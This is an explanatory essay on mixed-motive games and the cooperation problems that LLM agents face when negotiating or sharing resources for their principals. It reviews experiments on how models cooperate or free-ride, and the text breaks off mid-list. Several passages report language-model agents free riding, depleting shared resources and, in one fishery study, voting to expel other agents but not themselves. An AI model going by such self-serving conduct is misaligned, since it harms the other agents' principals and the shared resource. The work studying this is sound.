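# Mixed-motive games and the cooperation problems that AI agents inherit

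## What makes a game mixed-motive

A mixed-motive game is an interaction in which all the players would gain from cooperating, yet each has some reason to act against the others. Strikes, price wars, arms talks and traffic jams have this form, and so does almost any negotiation. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, analyses such situations with a handful of small examples, each a table with four cells. Mathematicians and economists devised these tables with people, firms and armies in mind. The tables now also apply to AI agents, because companies have begun to use agents that negotiate, sell and make enquiries for someone, and whoever they deal with often wants something different.

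### The basic terms in one table

Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep their cap or give it away to the other. The story comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), whose latest revision dates from October 2025. If a player's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other's cap 2, the results look like this, with Bill's number first in each cell:

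| | Rose gives (cooperates) | Rose keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps (defects)** | 3, 0 | **1, 1** |

Bill and Rose are the players, giving and keeping are their actions, and the numbers are payoffs. A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome, for whatever reason. A player cooperates by taking the action that serves the group if others take it too, and defects by serving themselves at the group's expense.

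A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff for that player, given what the others do. If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is his best response either way, so it is a dominant action, meaning one with a higher payoff than any alternative whatever the others do. The same is true for Rose. Each player can work this out from their own payoffs, without knowing what the other wants.

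So both keep, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. (A strategy is a plan for choosing actions; here it is a single action.) Bold figures mark the equilibria in this table and the ones that follow. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the usual reason for studying equilibria, which is that any other forecast of play defeats itself. If everyone believed it, at least one player would do better by acting differently. This leaves one rational prediction when a game has one equilibrium, but it doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect when there are several.

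Bill and Rose would both rather swap than stay at their equilibrium. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Neither can bring it about alone, because whoever gives while the other keeps falls to 0.

Four letters label the payoffs in any symmetric game of this kind. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Here T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. So far, only the order of each player's payoffs matters. Doubling all of Bill's payoffs, or adding 50 to each, changes none of his choices, and the argument does not depend on comparing his payoffs with Rose's.

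Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The prisoners are selfish, but the same four payoffs would produce the same result for unselfish players. These could be two relief agencies, each devoted to a different region and deciding whether to lend the other its trucks.

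### Pure conflict, pure coordination and the mixture

The prisoner's dilemma belongs to a large class of games that the economist Thomas Schelling named "mixed-motive". Game theorists of the 1950s had done their best work on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and had grouped everything else together as "nonzero-sum". In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) objected that this scheme overlooks a second extreme. The first extreme is pure conflict, where the players rank all outcomes in reverse order, and chess is the standard example. The second is pure coordination, where the players rank all outcomes identically and win or lose together, and charades might be the standard example. Most of what interested Schelling lay between these extremes.

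He illustrated all the possibilities with one story. Holmes and Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win when they get off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. This is not trivial, since two people with identical aims can still miss each other. The game is mixed-motive if both need to meet but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, because they share an interest in meeting but disagree about where.

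Schelling called this last kind a bargaining game or a mixed-motive game. "Mixed" refers to a player's relation to the other player, which is both cooperative and competitive, even though his own preferences may be perfectly clear. Schelling remarked that we have the word "partners" for one extreme and "opponents" for the other, but no good word for someone who is both.

Secrecy helps players in pure conflict and openness helps them in pure coordination, while a player in a mixed game has some use for both. Schelling describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz that shows this tension clearly. Two teams of three played a zero-sum game against each other by telephone, with all six telephones on one line. Teammates wanted exactly the same thing, but their opponents could hear whatever they said to coordinate.

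Another way to tell whether a two-player game is mixed-motive is to plot each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff along the bottom and the other's up the side. In pure conflict all the points lie on a falling line, and in pure coordination they lie on a rising one. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points joined by a rising line and at least one pair joined by a falling line. In Bill and Rose's game, the line from (1, 1) to (2, 2) rises, and the line from (0, 3) to (3, 0) falls.

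The test works only if the table includes everything the players can do. In Schelling's example, a partner in a common-interest project finds that he can threaten to sabotage it unless the other partner pays him. The possible payment adds a point off the rising line, which makes the game mixed. A game of pure conflict similarly becomes mixed when one player can offer the other compensation for giving in. This matters for agents that work in natural language, because their possible moves are whatever they can write, which usually includes an offer or a threat. In their survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) judge that most realistic settings with several agents combine cooperation and competition.

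### Four games and what goes wrong in each

In the prisoner's dilemma, the obstacle to cooperation is temptation, because a player does better by defecting even when certain that the other will cooperate. Other mixed-motive games lack this temptation or create it in different situations, but players can still fail to cooperate.

The story of the stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

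| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | **4, 4** | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | **2, 2** |

Each hunter should do what they expect the other to do, since waiting for the stag yields 4 rather than 3 if the other waits, and leaving for a hare yields 2 rather than 0 if the other leaves. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they wait. Neither gains by betraying a partner who waits, but fear of waiting alone can keep them both hunting hare, with 2 each. Hare also has the higher expected payoff (2.5 against 2) when the other hunter is equally likely to wait or leave, a property that game theorists call risk dominance.

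The remedies that could work in a real situation depend on which game it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection, associated with Sugden and Binmore, to using the prisoner's dilemma as the model of failed cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of that game, so the "problem" of reaching it would have no solution. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the hunters need only a reason to expect it of each other. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how many real situations are stag hunts and how many are prisoner's dilemmas.

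Holmes and Moriarty's last predicament is the game called the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | **10, 7** | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | **7, 10** |

Both joint choices are equilibria, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Trust does not help, since neither player wants to go anywhere alone. The obstacle is that the players disagree over which good outcome to have. They get nothing if both hold out for their favourite or if both give way.

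In chicken, two drivers approach each other on a road with room for one.

| | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| **Insist** | **4, 2** | 0, 0 |

In chicken, each driver does best to insist if the other will yield and to yield if the other will not, so the equilibria are the two outcomes in which only one driver yields. Mutual yielding is unstable because either driver could get 4 instead of 3 by insisting. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that he will not yield, but if both are convincing, they crash. This obstacle is called brinkmanship. Myerson uses a close relative of chicken to model property. Two players can each claim or leave an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if they fight. In the model, saying that the first player owns the asset means that the players follow the equilibrium in which the first claims it and the second defers.

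(The stag hunt, the battle of the sexes and chicken each have a further equilibrium in which the players choose at random, which the bold figures leave out.)

Two differences between payoffs, called greed and fear, distinguish three of the games from one another. Hunting stag and yielding count as cooperation. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T − R, the extra payoff for exploiting a cooperator, and fear as P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Neither term implies emotion, so both apply to programs as well as people.

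| Game | Pure equilibria | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect | 1 | 1 | temptation |
| Stag hunt | both stag; both hare | −1 | 2 | fear |
| Chicken | one insists, the other yields (two ways) | 1 | −2 | brinkmanship |
| Battle of the sexes | both A; both B | – | – | disagreement |

The battle of the sexes has dashes because it has no action that is cooperative in the usual sense. It is a mixed-motive game but, on a strict test, not a social dilemma, the narrower class in which individually rational choices can leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists three conditions for a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), a defector must do better than the cooperator he meets (T > S), and each player must prefer the other to cooperate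 whatever he does himself (R > S and T > P). The other three games meet all three conditions. The battle of the sexes fails the first because, if giving way counts as cooperating, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pay 0.

Changing the payoffs can easily turn one game into another, as *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) argues for disputes over shared resources. If a rule takes 1.5 from anyone who keeps a cap while receiving one, T in Bill and Rose's game drops from 3 to 1.5. T is then below R, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the rule also compensates the lone giver, raising S from 0 to 1.2, giving becomes the dominant action and the cooperation problem disappears.

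While the payoffs stay the same, though, a habit that succeeds in one game may be useless in another. Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, simulated learners playing many rounds of all four types. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most common strategy was to cooperate until the other player defected, then never cooperate again. In the battle of the sexes, the most common pair of strategies alternated between the two equilibria. The learners chose from a set of simple strategies, so the simulation is better evidence that the games differ than of how people or language models would play them.

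### Faithful agents and divided principals

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions in an environment, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several that companies already sell or run. Pine AI negotiates bills, cancels subscriptions and pursues complaints by phone for its users. Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability. 11x.ai conducts sales outreach for sales staff. Other agents negotiate with a company's vendors or screen the unsolicited messages in someone's inbox.

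*Loyal Agents* (2026) traces the economic theory of principals and agents to papers from 1976 and 1979 on delegation under conflicting interests and unequal information, where the worry is that the agent will serve itself. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* focuses more on how a loyal agent deals with others. Such an agent protects its principal's private information, holds the principal's stated position under pressure and declines requests that the principal did not authorise, but is not so defensive that it refuses the principal's own cooperative requests.

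Suppose a sales agent and an inbox agent each serve their principals perfectly. The seller wants the inbox owner's attention and the owner wants to save it, but occasionally a sale would suit them both. The agents are in a mixed-motive game even though both are loyal, because faithful agents reproduce whatever relation holds between their principals.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control problems, where an agent fails to act in line with its principal's preferences, from cooperation problems, where the agents fail to work well together. In its opening example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If the other car takes the motorway, a car gets 3 by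 joining it and 2 by taking the beachfront. If the other takes the beachfront, a car gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beachfront. The motorway is therefore the dominant choice, so both cars take it and each gets 3. If they split up and took turns on the motorway, they would average 4.

Congestion of this kind can come from a lack of skill, as when the cars cannot plan or communicate well enough to split up. It can also come from the objectives themselves, because both cars cannot have the motorway alone. Better models alone help only with the lack of skill. Sourbut and colleagues state that even when each principal controls its agent perfectly, the principals' losses can be arbitrarily large in a game's only Nash equilibrium. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 101, R = 100, P = 1 and S = 0, two perfectly faithful agents defect, and their principals get 1 each instead of 100.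 Raising T and R together increases this loss without limit.

In their model, each principal has exactly one agent, which makes every decision. In practice, a principal often sends clarifications and receives results while the agent works, and could step in. But a principal who steps in faces the same payoffs as the agent did. Stepping in helps when the principals can do something their agents could not, such as sign a contract.

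Agents can have mixed motives even when they all belong to one organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents for different business units that must compromise to meet a shared deadline. They may settle on a plan that is bad for all of them or that burdens one unit more than the rest. They may also withhold information, or shirk and rely on the others' work. These conflicts arise because an organisation that gives each agent its own target also gives them partly opposed interests, whether it means to or not.

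### Two senses of inheritance

AI agents inherit these problems in two ways. The first is through the situation itself. Temptation, fear, disagreement and brinkmanship arise from the payoffs, so they affect any agent that pursues a goal among others with different goals. Bill would have the same reason to keep his cap if he were a trading firm or a piece of software. Showing that an agent inherits a problem in this way requires only the payoff table and the assumption that the agent acts on it. How far language models act on the payoffs they face is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between testing and deployment.

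A language model also inherits from people, because it learns from human writing, which records how people behave in such situations and includes much theory about how they should. A search of Google Scholar for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a model's training data probably includes the game and its textbook answer many times. How people actually play does not match that answer. When Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row in 1950, the players did not settle into the constant defection that the equilibrium predicted. Developers then train the model further, traditionally to be helpful, harmless and honest. The resulting model may be more cooperative than its payoffs warrant, less cooperative, or cooperative only when the wording of the task resembles a situation in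 which people cooperate.

A formula that Hao and colleagues use for mixed-motive agents shows how the two inheritances interact. They write an agent's payoff as

u = α × (own payoff) + (1 − α) × (shared payoff),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on self-interest. Let the own payoff be the principal's, and the shared payoff the average of the two principals' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1.5 + 1.5α. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.5 − 1.5α and defecting 1. Both comparisons tip at α = 1/3. Below that, cooperation is dominant; above it, defection is. The incentives fix where the threshold lies, and an agent's learned dispositions help to decide which side of it the agent falls on.

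If developers trained two agents to have α below one third, their principals would get 2 each. But when an agent with α = 0.2 meets a strictly partisan one, with α = 1, the first cooperates and the second defects, so their principals get 0 and 3 respectively. Each principal therefore does better with a partisan agent than a considerate one, whichever kind the other sends. If both choose partisan agents for this reason, they get 1 each. Their choice of agent has the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's caps.

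## Free riding when defection always pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, it does not help a player to know what the other will do. Suppose Bill thinks that Rose will give away her cap with probability p. The advantage he expects from keeping his own cap is

p × (T − R) + (1 − p) × (P − S),

which is greed weighted by the chance that Rose cooperates, plus fear weighted by the chance that she defects. Both differences are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so the sum is positive for every p from 0 to 1. In the game with the caps both differences equal 1, so keeping is worth exactly 1 more to Bill whatever he believes. A promise from Rose changes nothing. If he doubts it he keeps his cap, and if he believes it p rises to 1 and he still keeps his cap.

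The argument assumes that Bill and Rose meet only once, and that his choice neither affects hers nor gives him evidence about it. Most remedies for the dilemma either make one of these assumptions false or change the payoffs.

### From two players to many

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit but leaves others to provide it. The usual model is the public goods game. Each of n players has one unit and either contributes it to a common fund or keeps it. The fund multiplies all contributions by k, and the players share the proceeds equally, whether or not they contributed.

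A player who expects m of the others to contribute faces these payoffs:

- keeping the unit: km/n + 1
- contributing it: k(m + 1)/n

Contributing a unit costs 1 and returns k/n to the contributor, so keeping it is better by 1 − k/n. This difference doesn't depend on m, just as p made no difference to Bill. Keeping is therefore dominant whenever k is below n. The group receives k for each unit contributed, so it gains whenever k is above 1. The dilemma exists when k lies between 1 and n. If k is below 1, contributions waste money, and if k is above n, each player profits from contributing even if nobody else does.

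Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, set k = 2 and use groups of several sizes, including 4 and 64. The formula gives these payoffs:

| | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a contributor on their own unit | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Advantage of keeping it | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Payoff to each if all contribute | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff to each if nobody does | 1 | 1 |
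| Payoff to a lone free rider | 2.5 | 2.97 |
| Payoff to a lone contributor | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Contributors needed before contributing beats universal defection | 3 | 33 |

Full cooperation is worth the same in the group of four and the group of 64, but the advantage of free riding is almost twice as large in the group of 64. The larger group also makes it harder for a few willing players to go ahead without the rest. For contributors to do better than they would if everyone defected, at least three players must contribute in the group of four and at least 33 in the group of 64.

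Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act on a common interest because each member gets only a small share of what their own effort produces. A small group may include someone whose share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost of the good, and who will provide it alone. Olson thought that large groups usually need compulsion, or rewards that go only to contributors.

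The table supports Olson because k stays at 2 while n grows, so the benefit of each contribution is split among more people. Some goods aren't diluted this way. A flood warning, for example, is worth as much to each resident of a large town as to each resident of a small one. If each contributed unit is worth 0.5 to every member, k is 2 in the group of 4 and 32 in the group of 64. The advantage of free riding is then 0.5 in both groups, but members of the larger group each forgo a payoff of 32 when cooperation fails. People also don't always behave as Olson expected. In some laboratory experiments, groups of up to 100 contributed about as much as small groups, even when one person's contribution had almost no effect. Large groups of AI agents may fare worse, since selfish strategies take over the larger groups in simulations by Willis and colleagues in which users copy whichever agents earn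 most.

### A stock that can collapse

In a commons, such as a fishing ground open to anyone, each user keeps the benefit of their own use but shares the harm with everyone else. H. Scott Gordon analysed the fishery this way in 1954. In a simple version, each of b boats catches 10 − b tonnes, and a trip costs the equivalent of 2 tonnes. Four boats each make a profit of 4 tonnes, or 16 in all. A fifth boat would make 3, so its owner sends it out, but it reduces the catch of the other four by 1 tonne each, and total profit falls to 15. Boats keep joining as long as a trip is profitable, and the eighth brings everyone's profit to zero. Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes the same incentive for a herdsman, who receives all the proceeds from adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing.

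A living resource also has a stock that carries over from one season to the next. In the model that Willis and colleagues use, a restrained user takes 1/(2n) of the stock each round and a greedy user takes twice as much, then the remainder regrows towards a limit. Suppose four users share a full stock of 16. If all four show restraint, each takes 2 and the remaining 8 regrow to 16. If one takes 4 instead, he gains an extra 2 immediately, but the stock recovers only to 13.5. Even if everyone shows restraint from then on, each user, including the greedy one, loses about 0.7 from smaller harvests over the following rounds. The greedy user still comes out about 1.3 ahead, while the group loses 2.8 in later harvests for his initial gain of 2. These gains and losses match a public goods game with k of about 1.4, but a commons can also fail permanently, because nothing remains to regrow if all four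 take 4 in the same round.

AI systems already draw on shared resources like this. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that gathered training data from small code-hosting websites so aggressively that some of the sites went down. This could happen without any operator wanting it, because each bore only a small part of the harm caused by its own traffic.

Elinor Ostrom documented that communities have often sustained a commons under their own rules. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models could do the same. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers. From a full lake, the group can take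 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models. Its groups made the resource last all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month and earned 20 units per agent, when steady restraint would have earned each agent 120.

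Much of this may not have been free riding. An agent that cared only about its own catch would still have had good reason to preserve the lake if it planned ahead. The agents often seemed not to understand the consequences of their catches. When asked to choose a catch without a group discussion, they chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Telling them what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount prolonged survival by four months on average. This also gave them the sustainable amount, so they didn't have to calculate it, though Piatti and colleagues present it as "what if everybody did that?" moral reasoning. Their clearest evidence on free riding comes from a variant in which a newcomer, instructed to care only about its own profit, joined four established GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

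In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the fishery. Each agent needs seven units a round and leaves the game for good if it runs out. With a plentiful lake, 52.5% of 40 runs lasted all twelve rounds without any agent starving. When the agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, 75.0% did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's, because Rehm counts a single starvation as failure. In 72.5% of the runs without laws, at least one agent lasted to the end.

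Rehm also let the lake shrink until it could sustain a catch of only 28, when the agents needed 35. The success rate was then 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Without savings, the lake could not feed all five agents even if they fished with restraint, so the group had to lose a member. The agents often proposed to expel someone but passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be expelled. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own expulsion rules 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent and 3% of the time when they turned out to remove itself. This is free riding in a vote, since every agent gains from a smaller group but wants someone else to leave.

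### The traveler's dilemma

Defection can also look unavoidable when it is not dominant, as in the traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner, separately, to claim a value. It pays both of them the lower claim, plus a bonus of 2 for the owner who made it and minus a penalty of 2 for the other. If the claims are equal, both owners simply receive that amount. Basu allowed claims from 2 to 100. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a version with claims from 2 to 5. The game is the same for both owners, so the table gives only the payoff to the one who chooses the row:

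| | Other claims 2 | Other claims 3 | Other claims 4 | Other claims 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 2** | **2** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Claim 3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Claim 4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Claim 5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

No single claim is best against every other claim. The best reply to 5 is 4, the best reply to 4 is 3, and the best reply to 3 or 2 is 2. But 4 weakly dominates 5, meaning that it never pays less and pays more if the other owner claims 4 or 5. A rational owner can therefore rule out 5. Once both have done so, 3 weakly dominates 4 in the same way, and once 4 is ruled out, 2 is better than 3 against either remaining claim. Both owners therefore claim 2, although each would have received 5 if both had claimed 5.

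The conclusion depends on much stronger assumptions than in the prisoner's dilemma, where Bill needed no opinion about what Rose would do. Here each owner must be confident that the other has ruled out 5, and that the other is confident of the same about them. If an owner thinks the other will claim 5 with probability q, and otherwise 2, then claiming 4 pays 6q on average and claiming 2 pays 2 + 2q, so the higher claim is better when q exceeds one half. In Basu's original game the chain of reasoning has 98 steps, and a reasonable doubt about any of them can stop it.

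### People cooperate anyway

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet many people cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites meta-analyses in which people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot experiments and contribute an average of 37.7% of what they have in public goods games. Reputation can't explain all of this, because people cooperate even when they are anonymous and meet only once.

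People also respond to payoff differences that should not matter to someone who wants only money. Defection is dominant whether mutual cooperation pays slightly more than mutual defection or far more. Yet *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, with 1,993 participants, in which people cooperated more when (R − P)/R, the proportional gain from cooperating together, was larger. Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 experiments, had instead found that the risk of cooperating alone best explained behaviour in one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed those data using only games in which T > R > P > S and mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff, the effect of risk was no longer significant. The figure of 37% is thus an average over games with different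 incentives and would change with the payoffs.

The game theorist Ken Binmore replies that people who cooperate in these experiments are not playing a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenter's table lists sums of money, but a payoff is supposed to reflect everything a player cares about. If Bill gives away his cap because he also wants Rose to be happy, the table should include the value he puts on her happiness, and keeping the cap may then not be dominant. Hao and colleagues' weighted payoff changes the game in this way once the weight on self-interest is below one third. Binmore goes further and treats payoffs as a summary of what a player would choose, so someone who would cooperate whatever the other player did has, by definition, R above T and S above P.

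The reply protects the dominance argument by giving up most of its predictive content. If every act of cooperation is taken as proof that the game was a different one, no experiment can count against the claim that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and the claim no longer predicts what people will do when given a table of monetary payoffs. Predicting their choices requires first establishing what they want, using evidence other than the choice in question. For example, a researcher could watch how people divide money with a partner who has no say, estimate how much they care about the partner's share, and use that to make a forecast of their play in the prisoner's dilemma that could turn out to be wrong.

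When an agent plays for someone else, only the principal's payoffs count. If two firms care only about profit, their game remains a prisoner's dilemma no matter how considerate their agents are.

### Reasoning and cooperation in language models

People may cooperate by instinct and turn selfish on reflection. In one well-known experiment, participants who decided faster contributed more to a public good, although the interpretation of this result is still disputed. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. Their public goods game has k = 2 and n = 4, as in the first column of the earlier table, with 100 points as the unit. Their prisoner's dilemma is Bill and Rose's with every payoff multiplied by 100. The prompt explains the payoffs and adds that everything else is uncertain, but does not tell the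 model what to aim for.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round public goods games when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its rate of cooperation dropped by about 60%. With fifteen steps it contributed a third of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. They then compared models from four companies with counterparts designed to reason before they answer. The numbers are cooperative choices out of 100:

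| Without / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / same model with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation falls in every pair, but by such different amounts that reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma without any explicit reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other aspects of their training, whereas the two Claude rows compare one model with reasoning off and on, and show a small effect. The experiment with written steps also uses a single model and shows a large effect, but GPT-4o generated those steps itself. In one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", and reasoning that begins with such a plan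 is likely to end in defection.

DeepSeek-V3 also shows how hard it is to forecast behavior from preferences. Given 100 points to divide with a passive partner, it gave away 49 on average, yet it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. A general concern for the partner does not easily explain both results. Adding a taste for equal shares and an expectation that the other player will defect could explain them, but only after the fact, which is the weakness of Binmore's reply.

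Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on its contributions. But groups with more o1 agents earned less in total. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gradually contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

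Newer models defect more consistently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. Tewolde and colleagues found near-total defection in four social dilemmas, with and without reasoning, and they cite work in which reasoning models also free-ride in public goods games with sanctions. Affonso found much more variation across 25 models, with cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Affonso's prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds, which gives players reasons to cooperate that a single round does not, so these rates are not very comparable to the human figure of 37%, although Affonso compares them.

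Evidence from one-shot games suggests that recent models behave more like the textbook player than people do. Reasoning may have made them more selfish in general, or it may only have made them better at working out which action has the higher payoff. A harmony game, in which cooperating is the dominant strategy, can help separate these explanations, because a generally uncooperative model would still defect while a model that follows the payoffs would cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that reasoning models cooperate almost uniformly in the harmony game, while models without reasoning are more likely to confuse it with a real dilemma. This evidence is preliminary, but it favours the second explanation.

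## Failing to cooperate for want of assurance

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the hunters fail to cooperate only because each fears waiting for the stag alone. They lack assurance, meaning a good enough reason to expect the other to wait.

The payoffs determine how confident a hunter must be that the other will wait. Waiting yields 4 if the other also waits and 0 if not, while hunting hare yields 3 or 2 respectively. If a hunter believes the other will wait with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p for waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for hunting hare. Waiting is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. A selfish hunter whose belief is above that threshold will therefore cooperate, whereas no value of p would change Bill's choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

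For any stag hunt, the required belief is

(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

The required belief is above one half when P − S is larger than R − T, or equivalently when T + P > R + S. Hare is risk-dominant when this inequality holds. In this game T + P is 5 and R + S is 4, so hare is risk-dominant. Affonso also uses a riskier version, with R = 5, T = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. Catching the stag is worth more there, but the required belief rises to 3/4 because the hare is worth more too.

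A promise to wait may not provide the assurance. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare gets 3 if the other waits and 2 if the other does not, so he wants the other to wait whether or not he will wait himself. As Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990, this gives him a reason to promise to wait even if he won't. If a hare were worth 2 regardless of what the other did, he would gain nothing by lying, and the probability he must assign to the other waiting before he waits himself would also fall to one half.

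### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Payoff dominance favours stag, because every player prefers that equilibrium, while risk dominance favours hare. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two conflict, but two results published in 1993 favour risk dominance.

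Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob derived the first from a model of trial and error. Imagine 30 hunters who meet repeatedly in random pairs. From time to time one of them reconsiders and picks whatever does best against the current mix, but occasionally picks the wrong action by mistake. Stag and hare are equally good choices when two thirds of the hunters hunt stag. Reaching that point takes ten mistakes if everyone starts out hunting stag, but twenty if everyone starts out hunting hare. When mistakes are rare, twenty are so much less likely than ten that the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

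"Almost all its time" can refer to a very long run. A population of 30 that starts with stag needs ten simultaneous errors to switch away from it. If hunters err once in a hundred decisions, the chance of that is about 1 in 10²⁰, so the population will in practice keep hunting stag. A group of six needs only two simultaneous errors to switch.

The result also assumes that hunters care only about their average payoff. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) adds a parameter β that gives extra weight to good outcomes when it is positive and to bad outcomes when it is negative. With the payoffs above, its formula puts the required share of stag hunters at 88% for β = −0.5 and 37% for β = 0.5. When the required share is below half, a population needs fewer mistakes to reach stag than to leave it, so the risk-seeking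 hunters end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

The second result, the global-games argument of Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, assumes slight uncertainty about the payoffs instead of mistakes. Suppose a hare is worth x whatever the other hunter does, while the stag is still worth 4 to each hunter if both wait and 0 to one who waits alone. There are two equilibria when x is between 0 and 4. Now suppose each hunter estimates x privately, with a small error.

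1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare, since nothing could make the stag worth more.
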